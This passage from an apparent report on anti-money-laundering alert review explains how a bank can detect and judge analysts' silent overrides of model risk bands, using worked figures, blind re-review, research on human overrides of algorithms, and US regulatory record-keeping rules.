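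Leaving out picks that offered no choice between bands can change the rate a great deal. An analyst who takes a lower-band alert on 30 of 250 picks seems to depart from the order 12% of the time, but if only 100 of the 250 offered a choice, the rate is 30%. *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) does the same in an experiment where online workers filled virtual grocery orders. Its main analysis counts only picks where an easier order could have gone ahead of an older, harder one, which were about 80% of all picks.

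Comparing bands is also better than comparing exact scores, because nobody should have to explain taking an alert ranked 41st before one ranked 40th.

Counting how often analysts pass over each alert helps to find the ones they avoid, perhaps because the customer's accounts are complicated. In a queue open to everyone, though, an alert that waits a day could collect hundreds of passes, because the hypothetical bank's analysts together make about 480 picks a day. The number of different analysts who passed over the alert is easier to interpret, because one person's habits don't explain why 25 people skipped the same high-band alert.

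The hypothetical bank sets deadlines for reviewing alerts but doesn't set the order in which analysts review them. The test therefore becomes useful there when a high-band alert misses its deadline, because it shows what the analysts were doing instead.

Lashkevich and colleagues measure the same thing in hours. For each case, they add up the time that the person who eventually handled it spent on cases that had become ready later. A bank could replace "later" with "in a lower band". They tested their method on 32 simulated logs of a loan application process, to which they had added known causes of delay. It found every cause they had added, but also reported 17 that they hadn't, so about 83% of its findings were correct. Some of the mistakes arose when a case was waiting for something the log didn't record and the worker sensibly did another case in the meantime. The method would make the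 same mistake with an analyst who works on other alerts while waiting for a branch to call back.

A bank could also check the order in which its analysts actually handle alerts. *Discovery of Decision Synchronization Patterns from Event Logs* (2026) describes a technique for working out priority rules from a log. If analysts had quietly adopted a rule such as "foreign transfers first", a technique like this might recover it. The researchers tested the technique on rules they had added to the logs themselves, so it may work less well on informal habits that people follow only some of the time.

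### Radiologists who departed from the queue

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when people choose the order of their work, using 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists. Like alert reviewers, radiologists work through long lists of cases, and each doctor in the study had a queue of scans. In its online appendix, the paper counts a departure whenever a doctor takes any case other than the first in the queue.

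Doctors tended to pick cases they expected to finish quickly and cases similar to one another. They departed from the order more often when the queue was longer or more varied, and as they gained experience.

Doctors might be more likely to depart when work was already going slowly, so comparing reading times with and without departures could mislead. But scans were assigned to the doctors' queues at random, so whether a queue contained a temptingly short case was largely luck. The researchers used this random variation to separate the effect of departing from other causes of slow reading.

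They found that departures made doctors slower, especially when they picked the shortest cases, though the effect shrank with experience. Health Imaging's *Rads who march their own worklist beat*, a news item based on a pre-publication Forbes post about the study, gives the increase in reading time as 13% and the total time lost as 2,494 hours a year. The basic estimates in the study's appendix range from about 5% to 11%, before allowing for experience or the kind of case chosen. The time spent choosing a case may plausibly explain the slowdown. Doctors who deliberately grouped similar cases also lost time, whereas those whose queues happened to group them saved time.

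If the 13% applied to a 20-minute alert review, each departure from the queue would add 2.6 minutes, and an analyst with 30 departures a month would lose a modest 78 minutes. The greater danger for a bank is that a risky alert waits while an analyst works on safe ones, which the study doesn't address. According to Health Imaging, the radiologists were supposed to take cases in order of arrival, not risk. The published results also cover speed, not whether doctors who departed from the queue missed more disease.

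In Kagan's experiment, which did measure accuracy, workers made errors in 17.2% of the medium-sized orders they took ahead of an older, larger one, compared with 9.0% of those they took in turn. The difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when Kagan compared each worker's out-of-turn orders with the same worker's other orders. So the workers who jumped the queue seem to have been less careful generally. But the within-worker comparison is too imprecise to rule out that jumping the queue also causes some errors. In a separate experiment, making people do easy orders first cut errors by about 30% compared with letting them choose.

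Grocery orders are very different from money laundering alerts, but the result is still a reason to review the closures of an analyst who often takes easy alerts first, without assuming that a fixed order would improve the closures.

How a firm counts work can also affect which cases people choose. Remote radiologists on a platform that lets them select their own scans appeared to put better-paid scans ahead of more urgent ones, according to research reported in Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*. This freedom can also lengthen waits for lower-priority images, according to WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results WVU research links delays* (2023). Alert analysts don't usually get a fee per alert, but the coordinators whom Gerlings and Constantiou interviewed tracked how many alerts each investigator closed and escalated. If managers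 judge analysts by such totals, an easy low-band alert counts as much as a difficult high-band one.

### Closures without the second signature

The test for closures is simpler. For every closed alert, the bank looks up the treatment its band required when it was closed and checks whether the log contains each step. At the hypothetical bank, a high-band alert needs a second reviewer's signature dated before the closure. After the bank has ruled out lost signatures and similar faults, one month's 1,000 high-band alerts might divide as follows.

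| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Escalated | 300 |
| Closed with the second signature | 590 |
| Closed without it, with a recorded exception and reason | 50 |
| Closed without it, with no recorded exception | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The bank had 50 + 60 = 110 overrides of this kind, and 60 of them were silent. Two rates follow:

silent override rate = 60 / 1,000 = 6%,

silent share of overrides = 60 / 110 = 55%.

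The 6% measures the scale of the problem, while the 55% indicates how much the bank can rely on its own register of exceptions. A manager who read only the register would find 50 overrides, each with a reason, and might think the process was working well.

The bank should always state the denominator, because the same 60 alerts are 8.6% of high-band closures and 0.6% of all alerts. Someone who wanted the problem to look small could truthfully quote only the 0.6%.

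Skipping the second reviewer's signature doesn't change the closure rate. Analysts closed 700 of 1,000 high-band alerts, or 70%, and the rate would be the same whether second reviewers had signed all 700 or none. A sudden rise in the rate might make a manager look more closely, but analysts can skip signatures without closing more alerts than before. Charts of each analyst's escalation rate have the same weakness, since an analyst with an average rate could still never ask for a signature.

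The bank should next check how the 60 closures are spread across the 40 analysts. They average 1.5 per analyst. If they fell at random, it would be ordinary for someone to have five, but the chance of any analyst reaching eight would be below 1%. If one analyst has 20, the bank probably has a problem with that analyst or that queue. If nearly everyone has one or two, it is more likely that second reviewers are hard to find, or that the system makes it too easy to close an alert without one.

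The same comparison works for the medium band, where an analyst can close an alert alone but must check all the listed evidence. If the list includes card takings and the log shows that the analyst never opened them, the closure was an override unless the analyst recorded a reason.

### Lowered priorities and overdue alerts

A bank can run the closure test correctly and still miss every silent override if it groups alerts by their latest band. Suppose someone had moved the 60 unsigned alerts from high to medium just before analysts closed them. The high band would then contain 940 alerts and 640 closures, all with a signature or a recorded exception, so its silent override rate would be zero. The medium band would grow from 3,000 to 3,060 alerts, a change that would be easy to miss.

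The bank should therefore group alerts by the band they had when the software raised them, compare that band with the one at closure, and check each reduction for a recorded reason. The checker also needs to look at the changes between the first and last values in the log. Someone could move the dealer's alert from high to medium on Monday, let an analyst close it alone on Tuesday and restore the high label on Wednesday, and the first and last values would still match.

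If the deadline restarts each time an alert changes owner, the alert can pass through four people in six working days without missing a deadline. Measuring every wait from the alert's arrival solves this.

The same clock also shows which alerts nobody has opened. A common mistake is to calculate lateness only from opened alerts. Suppose that, by the middle of the month, 500 high-band alerts have reached their deadline. Analysts opened 470 on time and 15 late, and the other 15 are still unopened. Among opened alerts, 15 of 485 were late, or 3%. The correct figure is 30 of 500, or 6%, because it includes the unopened alerts, which are the worst cases.

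Analysts can meet a deadline for opening an alert by opening it for three seconds and leaving it. The bank can catch this by also measuring the time from the first opening to the first record viewed.

It helps to break down the wait for each overdue alert by cause. The dealer's alert might wait five working days because its owner was on leave for two, spent half a day on other high-band alerts and worked on lower-band ones for the remaining two and a half. The alert then missed its deadline because the owner took alerts out of order and nobody reassigned it during the leave. Lashkevich and colleagues applied a similar breakdown to a factory's log of 225 cases and 46 workers or machines. They found that 9% of the waiting time came from work done out of turn, while 57% came from periods when the worker or machine needed was unavailable. A bank may not resemble a factory, but it makes sense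 to check the staff calendar before accusing anyone of avoiding an alert.

### Warning signs in the log

Some patterns suggest that an analyst didn't really review an alert, even if every required step appears in the log. These patterns aren't overrides on their own and shouldn't count toward the silent override rate.

Bulk closure is the easiest unrecorded override to find. An analyst who closes 30 alerts in two minutes can't have done a normal 20-minute review between closures, but might have reviewed all 30 earlier in the day and saved the closures for the end. You can usually tell which happened from the times the analyst opened the alerts and their records.

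A very short review is harder to judge. An experienced analyst may need only a minute for a familiar customer with an obvious explanation, while a file left open over lunch can make a careless review look thorough. Comparing reviews within the same alert type and band helps. A review time shorter than the required records take to load is stronger evidence of an inadequate review.

People who write similar notes all day often copy their reasons, and a standard sentence can be accurate. Reviewers should look for notes that don't fit the alert, such as one that mentions another customer's name or a clearance sale at a business that sells no goods. Software can find possible copies by removing names and amounts from the notes and comparing the remaining text.

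These signs also apply to second reviewers. If one of them signs 25 closures in three minutes, the closure test will count all 25 among the 590 that met the requirement.

None of this amounts to proof, because most of the closures that a warning sign flags may have been properly reviewed. Suppose 1% of the bank's 9,460 monthly closures, or about 95, had no real review. A warning sign that flags 80% of those, and 10% of the properly reviewed closures, would flag 76 bad closures and about 937 good ones, so only about one flagged closure in 13 would be bad. That is still far better than the one in 100 in a random sample, so the warning sign is useful for choosing files to read, but it is far too weak a basis for disciplining staff.

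### Innocent explanations

Before treating a finding as an override, the bank should check a few ordinary causes that can produce the same pattern in the log.

Linked alerts can produce false findings in both the order test and the closure test. An analyst who has just reviewed a dealer's high-band alert may go straight on to two low-band alerts about the same dealer, because the facts are fresh. The order test would count both picks as out of order. To avoid this, the bank can treat linked alerts as a group that takes the rank of its highest member. In the closure test, the problem is how signatures are stored. If a second reviewer signs once for 12 alerts about one customer and the system stores the signature on only one of them, the test will wrongly count the other 11 as silent overrides.

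Specialist skills affect which alerts an analyst could have taken. Gerlings and Constantiou describe investigators in teams built around particular types of alert or knowledge of local regulations. If an analyst trained only on foreign transfers doesn't take a cash alert, that shouldn't count as passing it over. The bank needs a dated list, drawn up beforehand, of which alerts each analyst could handle. Without one, someone could excuse a skipped alert by claiming afterwards that the analyst lacked the skill.

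System faults cause some missing steps. A sign-off screen may fail for an afternoon, or two systems' clocks may disagree, so that a signature seems to follow a closure when it came first. These faults usually affect several people at about the same time. If 20 missing signatures from 15 analysts all fall between two and four o'clock on the same Thursday, the checker should call IT before calling the analysts.

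A score can also change after the decision. Suppose the dealer's alert was in the medium band when an analyst closed it alone on Tuesday, and a further deposit pushed the score into the high band that night. Anyone who tests the closure against Wednesday's score will report a missing signature, although the analyst followed the policy. The log therefore needs to record the score at the time of the decision. If the model lowers a score from high to medium before anyone has reviewed the alert, the bank has to specify whether the original deadline and signature requirement still apply. Without that rule, a checker can't tell whether closing the alert alone was an override.

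If no ordinary cause fits, the checker can ask the analyst what happened, preferably within days. Even a good explanation doesn't turn a silent override into a recorded one. The bank can add the explanation to the file with its true date and still count the override as silent.

The bank also has to keep track of the cases it excludes. Coordinators who change priorities could use labels such as "specialist skill" and "system fault" to excuse their own overrides. A person outside the team should approve the exclusions, and the monthly figures should give the number of cases found, the number excluded and the reason for each exclusion. If the tests found 85 closures without a signature or an exception and the bank excluded 25, a reader should be able to see why it excluded each one.

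## Judging whether an override was right

The hypothetical bank's 60 silent closures broke its rule on second signatures, but the analysts may still have been right to close those alerts. Someone has to review the alerts again to find out, and almost nobody does this in ordinary work.

### Why the bank rarely finds out

An investigator will probably notice if an analyst needlessly escalates the furniture dealer's alert, but if the analyst wrongly closes it, the bank's records will look just as they would if the dealer were innocent. Most of the mistakes a bank knows about are therefore needless escalations. A manager who relied on known mistakes would conclude that analysts escalate too much, however many launderers they had missed. SARs don't provide the missing evidence, because they record only suspicion, and closed alerts don't lead to them.

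Courts have a similar problem with bail, because they can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases that person before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm that recommended whom to release. Under the most and least favourable assumptions about detained defendants' missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

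A bank can judge an override more easily than a court can because it can reopen a closed alert. The deposit records and branch notes are still on file, so an investigator can apply the written criteria to them and decide whether the analyst should have escalated the alert.

### Re-reviewing the 60 silent closures

The bank gives the 60 silent closures to senior investigators without telling them that those alerts are unusual. It mixes in 60 of the month's 590 signed-off high-band closures, chosen at random, and 40 escalated alerts so that the investigators don't assume every file was a closure. They see only the facts available on the original date, and the bank hides the signature field because a blank one would reveal a silent closure. Two investigators decide each alert separately, and a third settles any disagreement. At 20 minutes a review, the first two reviews of all 160 alerts take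 about 107 hours.

An investigator who says they would have escalated the alert has to name the condition it met and say why the file contained no adequate explanation. Otherwise, the answer might reflect only a stricter personal threshold.

Suppose the re-review gives these results.

| High-band closures | Reviewed | Should have been escalated | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent overrides | 60 of 60 | 9 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
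| Signed off by a second reviewer | 60 of 590 | 2 | 3% | 1% to 11% |

The investigators reviewed every silent closure the bank found that month, so the nine wrong ones are a complete count. The interval matters only if the bank wants to know how risky silent closures are in general, since another month's 60 would give a different number. They checked only a sample of 60 of the 590 signed-off closures and found two mistakes. That suggests about 20 mistakes among all 590, though anything from about 5 to 67 is plausible. More of the month's wrong closures may therefore have been signed off than silent, because signed-off closures are ten times as common.

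The intervals overlap between 8% and 11%, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Compared directly, the two rates differ by 12 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 23. If both kinds of closure were equally reliable, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The bank can say that silent closures are probably worse, but not that they are four or five times as likely to be wrong, because the results are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a twentyfold one.

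A larger sample would narrow the intervals. If the same rates held for three months, with 27 mistakes in 180 silent closures and 6 in 180 signed-off ones, the intervals would be about 11% to 21% and 2% to 7%. The bank could then be confident that silent closures were mistaken more often.

Reviewing more files wouldn't remove the investigators' own mistakes. If they wrongly object to 3% of good closures, they will count about two good closures as mistakes in any 60 files. That could account for all the mistakes they found among the signed-off closures, but it would leave about seven of the nine among the silent closures unexplained.

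A larger sample also wouldn't explain why the silent closures were worse. Analysts who skip the signature might be careless, or they might decide as well as anyone else but lack a colleague to catch their mistakes. The bank can get some idea of which is true by counting how often second reviewers refuse to sign. Suppose they rightly refused 50 proposed closures that month and let through the estimated 20 mistakes. Then 70 of 640 first decisions (11%) were wrong, not much better than the 15% for silent closures. In that case, most of the harm would come from the missing check.

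On these figures, the second signature is well worth the time. Skipping it 60 times saved 20 hours of work but let through about seven more wrong closures than the bank would expect among 60 that had the second signature, or about one for every three hours saved.

Alerts reviewed late need a different test, because the analyst may still make the right decision. If an analyst escalates the dealer's alert after leaving it unopened for nine days, the investigator should check how much money left the account after the deadline.

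### Evidence that arrives later

Sometimes a bank happens to look at a closed alert again, because the police ask for the dealer's records or the dealer's account raises a new alert. This can reveal wrong closures that the bank's sample missed, but it is a poor way to estimate how many there are. Police requests may come years later, and some follow from SARs, which the bank never files on closed alerts. A new alert doesn't necessarily mean the earlier closure was wrong, since an innocent shop with odd habits may raise one every month.

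Some banks' systems prevent repeat alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank describes a rule that stopped many accounts from raising another alert within 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three monitoring rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. At such a bank, three months without a new alert would be no evidence that closing the previous one was right.

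Later events can make a reasonable decision look bad. An analyst who closed an alert about a customer's cash deposits in March may have been right on the facts available then, even if the customer starts sending money abroad in May. An investigator who knew that the police had since called about the customer would probably find the March deposits more suspicious. The bank should therefore send the March file for blind re-review without any later information, alongside files from customers who raised no further concerns.

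Banks usually learn the outcome sooner in payment fraud, because victims complain. But they still won't learn whether a blocked payment was genuine unless the customer objects.

Newer systems have the same gap in their results. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. It reports that in a one-month trial with three full-time analysts, the yield rate rose from 61% to over 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The higher yield means analysts saw fewer false alarms, but it doesn't show how many mules the software missed, because nobody investigated the accounts it didn't flag.

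### What happened when people overrode algorithms

Researchers have studied overrides more closely in courts, hiring and child protection than in banks. The bail study, the most thorough of these, covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained, for an overall override rate of 18%.

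A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct among those released, even without being any better at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and her co-authors therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate.

A positive Δ means the judge's choices made outcomes worse. The study used the court's near-random assignment of cases to estimate the outcomes it couldn't observe. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's cases show how defendants below that score behave when released. Where no judge was that lenient, the study extrapolated from judges with different release rates.

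On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of its usual level. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges chose no better than they would have by picking cases at random. Angelova and colleagues kept their headline finding in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

A bank could make a similar comparison. Suppose an analyst escalates 160 of 3,000 alerts in a year, and 70 of them are also among the 160 with the highest scores. That leaves 90 lower-scoring alerts that the analyst escalated and 90 higher-scoring alerts that the analyst did not. If blind investigators would escalate 30 of the first group and 20 of the second, the analyst did better than the bank would have done by escalating the 160 highest-scoring alerts.

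Hiring managers also tended to do worse when they overrode the score. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that used an online test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. Managers could make exceptions to the ratings, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, and on average they made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time in the job. At the firms where output could be measured, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

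They also partly solved the problem of missing outcomes. Managers sometimes passed over high-scoring applicants but hired them in a later month, so they could see how both choices turned out. Green and yellow applicants hired later stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them. The study's main weakness is that it has no data on job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception.

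Child protection workers did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. If the model's estimate of the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the system labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. This is much like needing a second signature to close a high-band alert.

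A software fault then made the system show some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. Workers sent 66% of all "mandatory" reports for investigation, but 57% of those given that label by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports showing scores of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

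The investigations supported those choices. Among the families they visited in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. As usual, this evidence is incomplete, because nobody visited the families whose reports the workers dropped.

### Following a score to avoid blame

People can also follow a recommendation without believing it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases from Kentucky, where many judges already knew each defendant's risk level before June 2011. A new law then recommended that judges not require money for release from defendants at low or moderate risk. The law did not change how risk was calculated, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so their cases served as a comparison.

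For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright thinks judges had less to fear from a mistake if they could say they had followed the recommendation. The study doesn't measure whether their overrides were right, but it suggests caution about treating agreement with a score as evidence of a right decision, because an analyst who closes a low-band alert may just be choosing the option nobody will criticise.

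Closer scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. A bank that publicly ranked its analysts by number of overrides might likewise reduce overrides without improving decisions.

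Recorded reasons are also weak evidence that an override was well considered. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by just saying "flight risk" over the phone. The hypothetical bank should therefore re-review its 50 recorded overrides as well as the 60 silent ones.

### When an analyst knows better than the score

An override is most likely to help when the person knows something relevant that the model lacks or has wrong. The hotline workers could hear the call and open the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether workers trained with the score from the start would do as well.

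The bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have made better use of facts that it didn't use. In a survey, they gave more weight than other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence after being released before trial.

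An analyst has a good reason to disagree with a high score for the furniture dealer if a note shows that the usual branch was shut and the model can't read branch notes. The analyst may also know that the escalation criteria have changed since the bank trained the model. Remembering another furniture shop that laundered money last month is a much worse reason to disagree with a low score. And if the analyst looks at the same deposits as the model and merely feels that they matter less, the evidence from bail and hiring gives little reason to trust the analyst over the score.

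The bank can test this on its own overrides. Before the re-review, someone sorts the 60 silent closures by whether the file contains a relevant fact that the model didn't use. Suppose that in the re-review, one of the 25 closures with such a fact turns out to be wrong (4%), compared with eight of the 35 without one (23%). The numbers are small, but a similar pattern over several months would be a reason to give the model the missing facts, or to require a second signature, especially when an analyst has no new fact to offer.

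Identifying the analysts whose judgement beats the score is harder. Successful and unsuccessful bail judges had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates too imprecise to measure each judge's performance reliably. A bank with 60 silent closures spread among 40 analysts cannot measure each analyst's performance reliably from one month's re-review.

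Alert review probably resembles the hotline more than the bail court. The judges generally decided from a short report, before hearings that lasted under five minutes, while an analyst can spend 20 minutes reading the customer's records. But analysts rarely learn how their cases turned out, and a launderer has more reason than most hotline callers to prepare a convincing explanation.

Experiments with fraud analysts come closer to this work, although they were designed to test explanations of a fraud model's score. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts accepted or declined online payments that a real fraud model was unsure about, and could see the payment details, the score and an explanation of it. In a later experiment, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), one analyst said the task was much less stressful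 than real work because there were far fewer payments to review in the time available. People may catch mistakes in those conditions that they would miss on a busy day.

### How wrong closures train the model

A wrong closure can affect more than one customer if the bank later uses it to train the model. Suppose 20% of alerts about split cash deposits and 20% of those about money mules deserve escalation. Analysts recognise all the real cash cases but wrongly close 30% of the real mule cases. For simplicity, assume they never escalate an innocent customer.

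| | Split cash deposits | Money mules |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserve escalation | 200 | 200 |
| Analysts escalate | 200 | 140 |
| Rate the model learns | 20% | 14% |

The model learns an escalation rate of 0.20 × (1 − 0.30) = 14% for mule alerts and ranks them below the cash alerts, although the two types are equally risky. A standard accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because analysts do escalate 14% of mule alerts, as the model predicts. Tests on artificial data may miss it too, because artificial labels may not reflect the noise and reporting delays of real ones, as *TRACK* (2026) warns about its own public datasets.

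The lower ranking matters most if the bank can't review every alert. Suppose it has time for 1,200 of these 2,000. If it reviewed 600 of each type, analysts would escalate 120 cash cases and 84 mule cases, or 204 in total. If it followed a ranking based only on these learned rates, it would review all 1,000 cash alerts and 200 mule alerts, and analysts would escalate 200 cash cases and 28 mule cases. A manager would see total escalations rise to 228 for the same amount of work, even though the number of mule cases caught had fallen by two-thirds.

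The next version of the model could be much worse. If the bank counts the 800 unreviewed mule alerts as innocent, the model will learn a rate of 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%. Leaving them out of the training data keeps the learned rate at about 14%, provided that the 200 reviewed alerts were typical. The rate stays below 20% because the analysts' mistakes are still in the data.

The hypothetical bank has enough staff to review every alert, but its mule alerts might still drop from the high band to the medium band, where one analyst can close them alone. More wrong closures could then go undetected and lower the learned rate again.

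Blind re-review can correct the estimate if it covers ordinary closures as well as overrides. Analysts closed 860 of the 1,000 mule alerts, and 60 of those closures were wrong. A random sample of 200 should turn up about 14 mistakes, or 7%. The corrected rate is

14% + (86% × 7%) = 20%.

Correcting only those 14 labels would hardly affect the model, because about 46 other wrong closures would remain in the data. The bank can instead train on the 200 sampled closures and give each one a weight of 4.3, since they represent 860 alerts. The correction works only if the senior investigators recognise mules better than the analysts do.

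### What U.S. Bank found below its alert limits

A bank that reviews only its highest-ranked alerts can also test a sample from just below the cut-off. U.S. Bank did this for five years, starting in 2007. Its software had 22 monitoring rules, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. Investigators then reviewed samples of the alerts that fell just below the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the previous year had led to a SAR.

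Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that the bank would review more alerts. Instead, the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank had kept the caps because they let it employ fewer investigators. In 2012, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators.

Around 2014, a consultant hired by the bank again reviewed activity below the caps. Of 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but the caps had kept from raising an alert, 26 (38%) had unusual activity for which the consultant found no reasonable explanation. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 28% and 50%.

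The bank then re-examined old transactions in a much larger review, called a look-back, which covered its alert limits and other gaps in its monitoring. The review generated more than 24,000 new alerts and led to 2,121 late SARs on over $700 million of activity. That is about one SAR for every 11 alerts, far below the 50% in the earlier tests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the look-back also covered customers and money transfers outside the capped rules. But we would expect some drop, since the tests sampled alerts that had only just missed the cut-off, and a bank shouldn't assume that lower-ranked alerts are equally suspicious.

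The case shows that a bank can have strong evidence of missed cases and still not act on it. It doesn't show how often analysts' closures are wrong, because no analyst had closed these alerts. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million. In a later case, it imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations.

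## What regulators require firms to record

An American bank must keep every suspicious activity report (SAR) it files, with the supporting documents, for five years. No similar rule requires it to record when an analyst closes a high-band alert without the required second signature. Any obligation to record this comes mostly from the bank's own policy.

### Law and guidance

The binding American law on alert review is quite general. In FinCEN's (2026) summary, a bank's anti-money-laundering programme needs internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer and staff training. Separate regulations require the bank to file SARs. The hypothetical bank's second signature is one way to provide internal controls, but the law doesn't require it.

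Supervisors also issue guidance, such as the FFIEC manual and the guidance on model risk. A bank doesn't break the law just by departing from guidance, though over time people can start to treat it as binding. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. People gradually took this to require a separate review of the customer after each SAR. In their October 2025 answers, FinCEN and the other regulators said that there is no such requirement.

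The law may soon change. FinCEN has proposed reforming the programme requirements and took comments until June 9, 2026. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a notice for a sponsored webinar, still described how banks should prepare for a final rule.

### Decisions not to file a SAR

Under the FFIEC manual's older text, banks should document each SAR decision, including the specific reason for filing or not filing. FinCEN and the other regulators contradicted this in their 2025 answers, which state that there is "no requirement or expectation" that a bank document a decision not to file. FinCEN had previously only encouraged such documentation. If a bank chooses to write a note, a short statement is usually enough, though a complex investigation may justify more.

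The answers should prevail because the manual's notice defers to them. But the FFIEC examination procedures still contain the older approach. Under these procedures, examiners are supposed to check whether the bank has procedures for documenting decisions not to file, to sample such decisions, and to judge whether the documentation is adequate.

The best reading of the texts together is probably that an examiner should no longer fault a bank merely because a note is missing, but can still ask whether the decision was reasonable. Without a note, the bank would have to reconstruct its reasoning, perhaps months later. For the furniture dealer, two sentences would be enough: "Card takings rose with cash during the sale. Usual branch was shut on the day of the third deposit." At one minute each, notes for the 540 alerts escalated in a month would take investigators at the hypothetical bank nine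 hours.

Under the 2025 answers, staff must still follow the bank's own rules. The regulators say documentation need not go beyond what the bank's internal policies, procedures and controls require. Analysts at the hypothetical bank therefore still have to answer each escalation condition in writing before closing a high- or medium-band alert. If the bank wants less paperwork, it should change the policy openly.

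### Why an override needs its own record

A decision not to file a SAR concerns the customer's activity, while an override concerns how the bank handled the alert. If an analyst closes the dealer's alert without the second signature, the person who decides on SARs never sees it. Even if every closed alert counts as a decision not to file, a note about the clearance sale wouldn't explain the missing signature.

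| What happened to the dealer's alert | What American regulators expect the bank to record |
|---|---|
| The bank filed a SAR | The SAR and its supporting documents, kept for five years |
| An investigator decided against a SAR | No note required, and a short one usually suffices |
| An analyst closed it at first review | What the bank's own procedures require |
| An analyst closed it without the second signature | No specific rule, but the bank's own policy may require a reason |

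The five-year rule in the first row covers documents that helped the bank decide it had to file a report. It doesn't obviously cover the records of closed alerts, but a bank that deletes those records early can't re-review the alerts or check old overrides. It would be simplest to keep them for five years too.

A SAR is confidential, and so is any information that would reveal whether one exists. If an override log has a column showing which alerts led to a SAR, the bank should restrict access to the log and remove that column before sending the log to the company that supplies its scoring model.

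Examiners can find overrides even though no rule tells the bank to log them. The FFIEC procedures have examiners follow an alert through the entire process and later sample decisions. At the hypothetical bank, a random sample of 20 high-band closures would include at least one silent override about 84% of the time. The examiner would still have to compare the file with the bank's policy to notice the missing signature.

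A bank can also lose some protection if an analyst skips a required step. Under the FFIEC manual, examiners shouldn't criticise a bank for failing to file a SAR if it has an established decision process, followed its own procedures and decided not to file, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A bank whose analyst skipped the second signature would struggle to show that it had followed its own procedures.

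This gives banks an awkward incentive, because the hypothetical bank could eliminate all 60 silent overrides by dropping the second signature from its policy. Its records would look better, but analysts would still have wrongly closed the nine alerts that investigators found among those 60. The bank would also lose the check on the other 640 closures. A manager who proposes such a change should have to show that the second signature isn't catching mistakes.

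A bank can still be penalised for a failed review process even though no specific rule covers overrides. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America in October 2026 for violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules. The law firm says the OCC found that the bank had filed no SAR for 18% to 44% of potentially suspicious activity, partly because it had too few investigators and its automated systems hadn't opened cases when they should have. The OCC also found that inadequate training and escalation procedures had contributed.

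The case shows that regulators can treat poor escalation procedures as part of a failure to report, although the law firm doesn't mention anyone at the bank overriding an AI score. Britain's FCA similarly criticised Monzo for its lack of guidance on investigating alerts. A bank can't defend a missed report by pointing out that no rule required it to log overrides.

### What the 2011 model guidance said about overrides

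Until April 2026, American guidance covered overrides directly. The OCC (2011) told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to "track and analyze override performance". It said that a model often needed revision if overrides were frequent or consistently improved on the model's results.

This advice works only if the bank knows about the overrides. At the hypothetical bank, anyone monitoring the model from the register of exceptions would estimate the rate of missing signatures in the high band at 5%, when it was 11%. They also couldn't tell whether the silent overrides had better or worse outcomes than the recorded ones.

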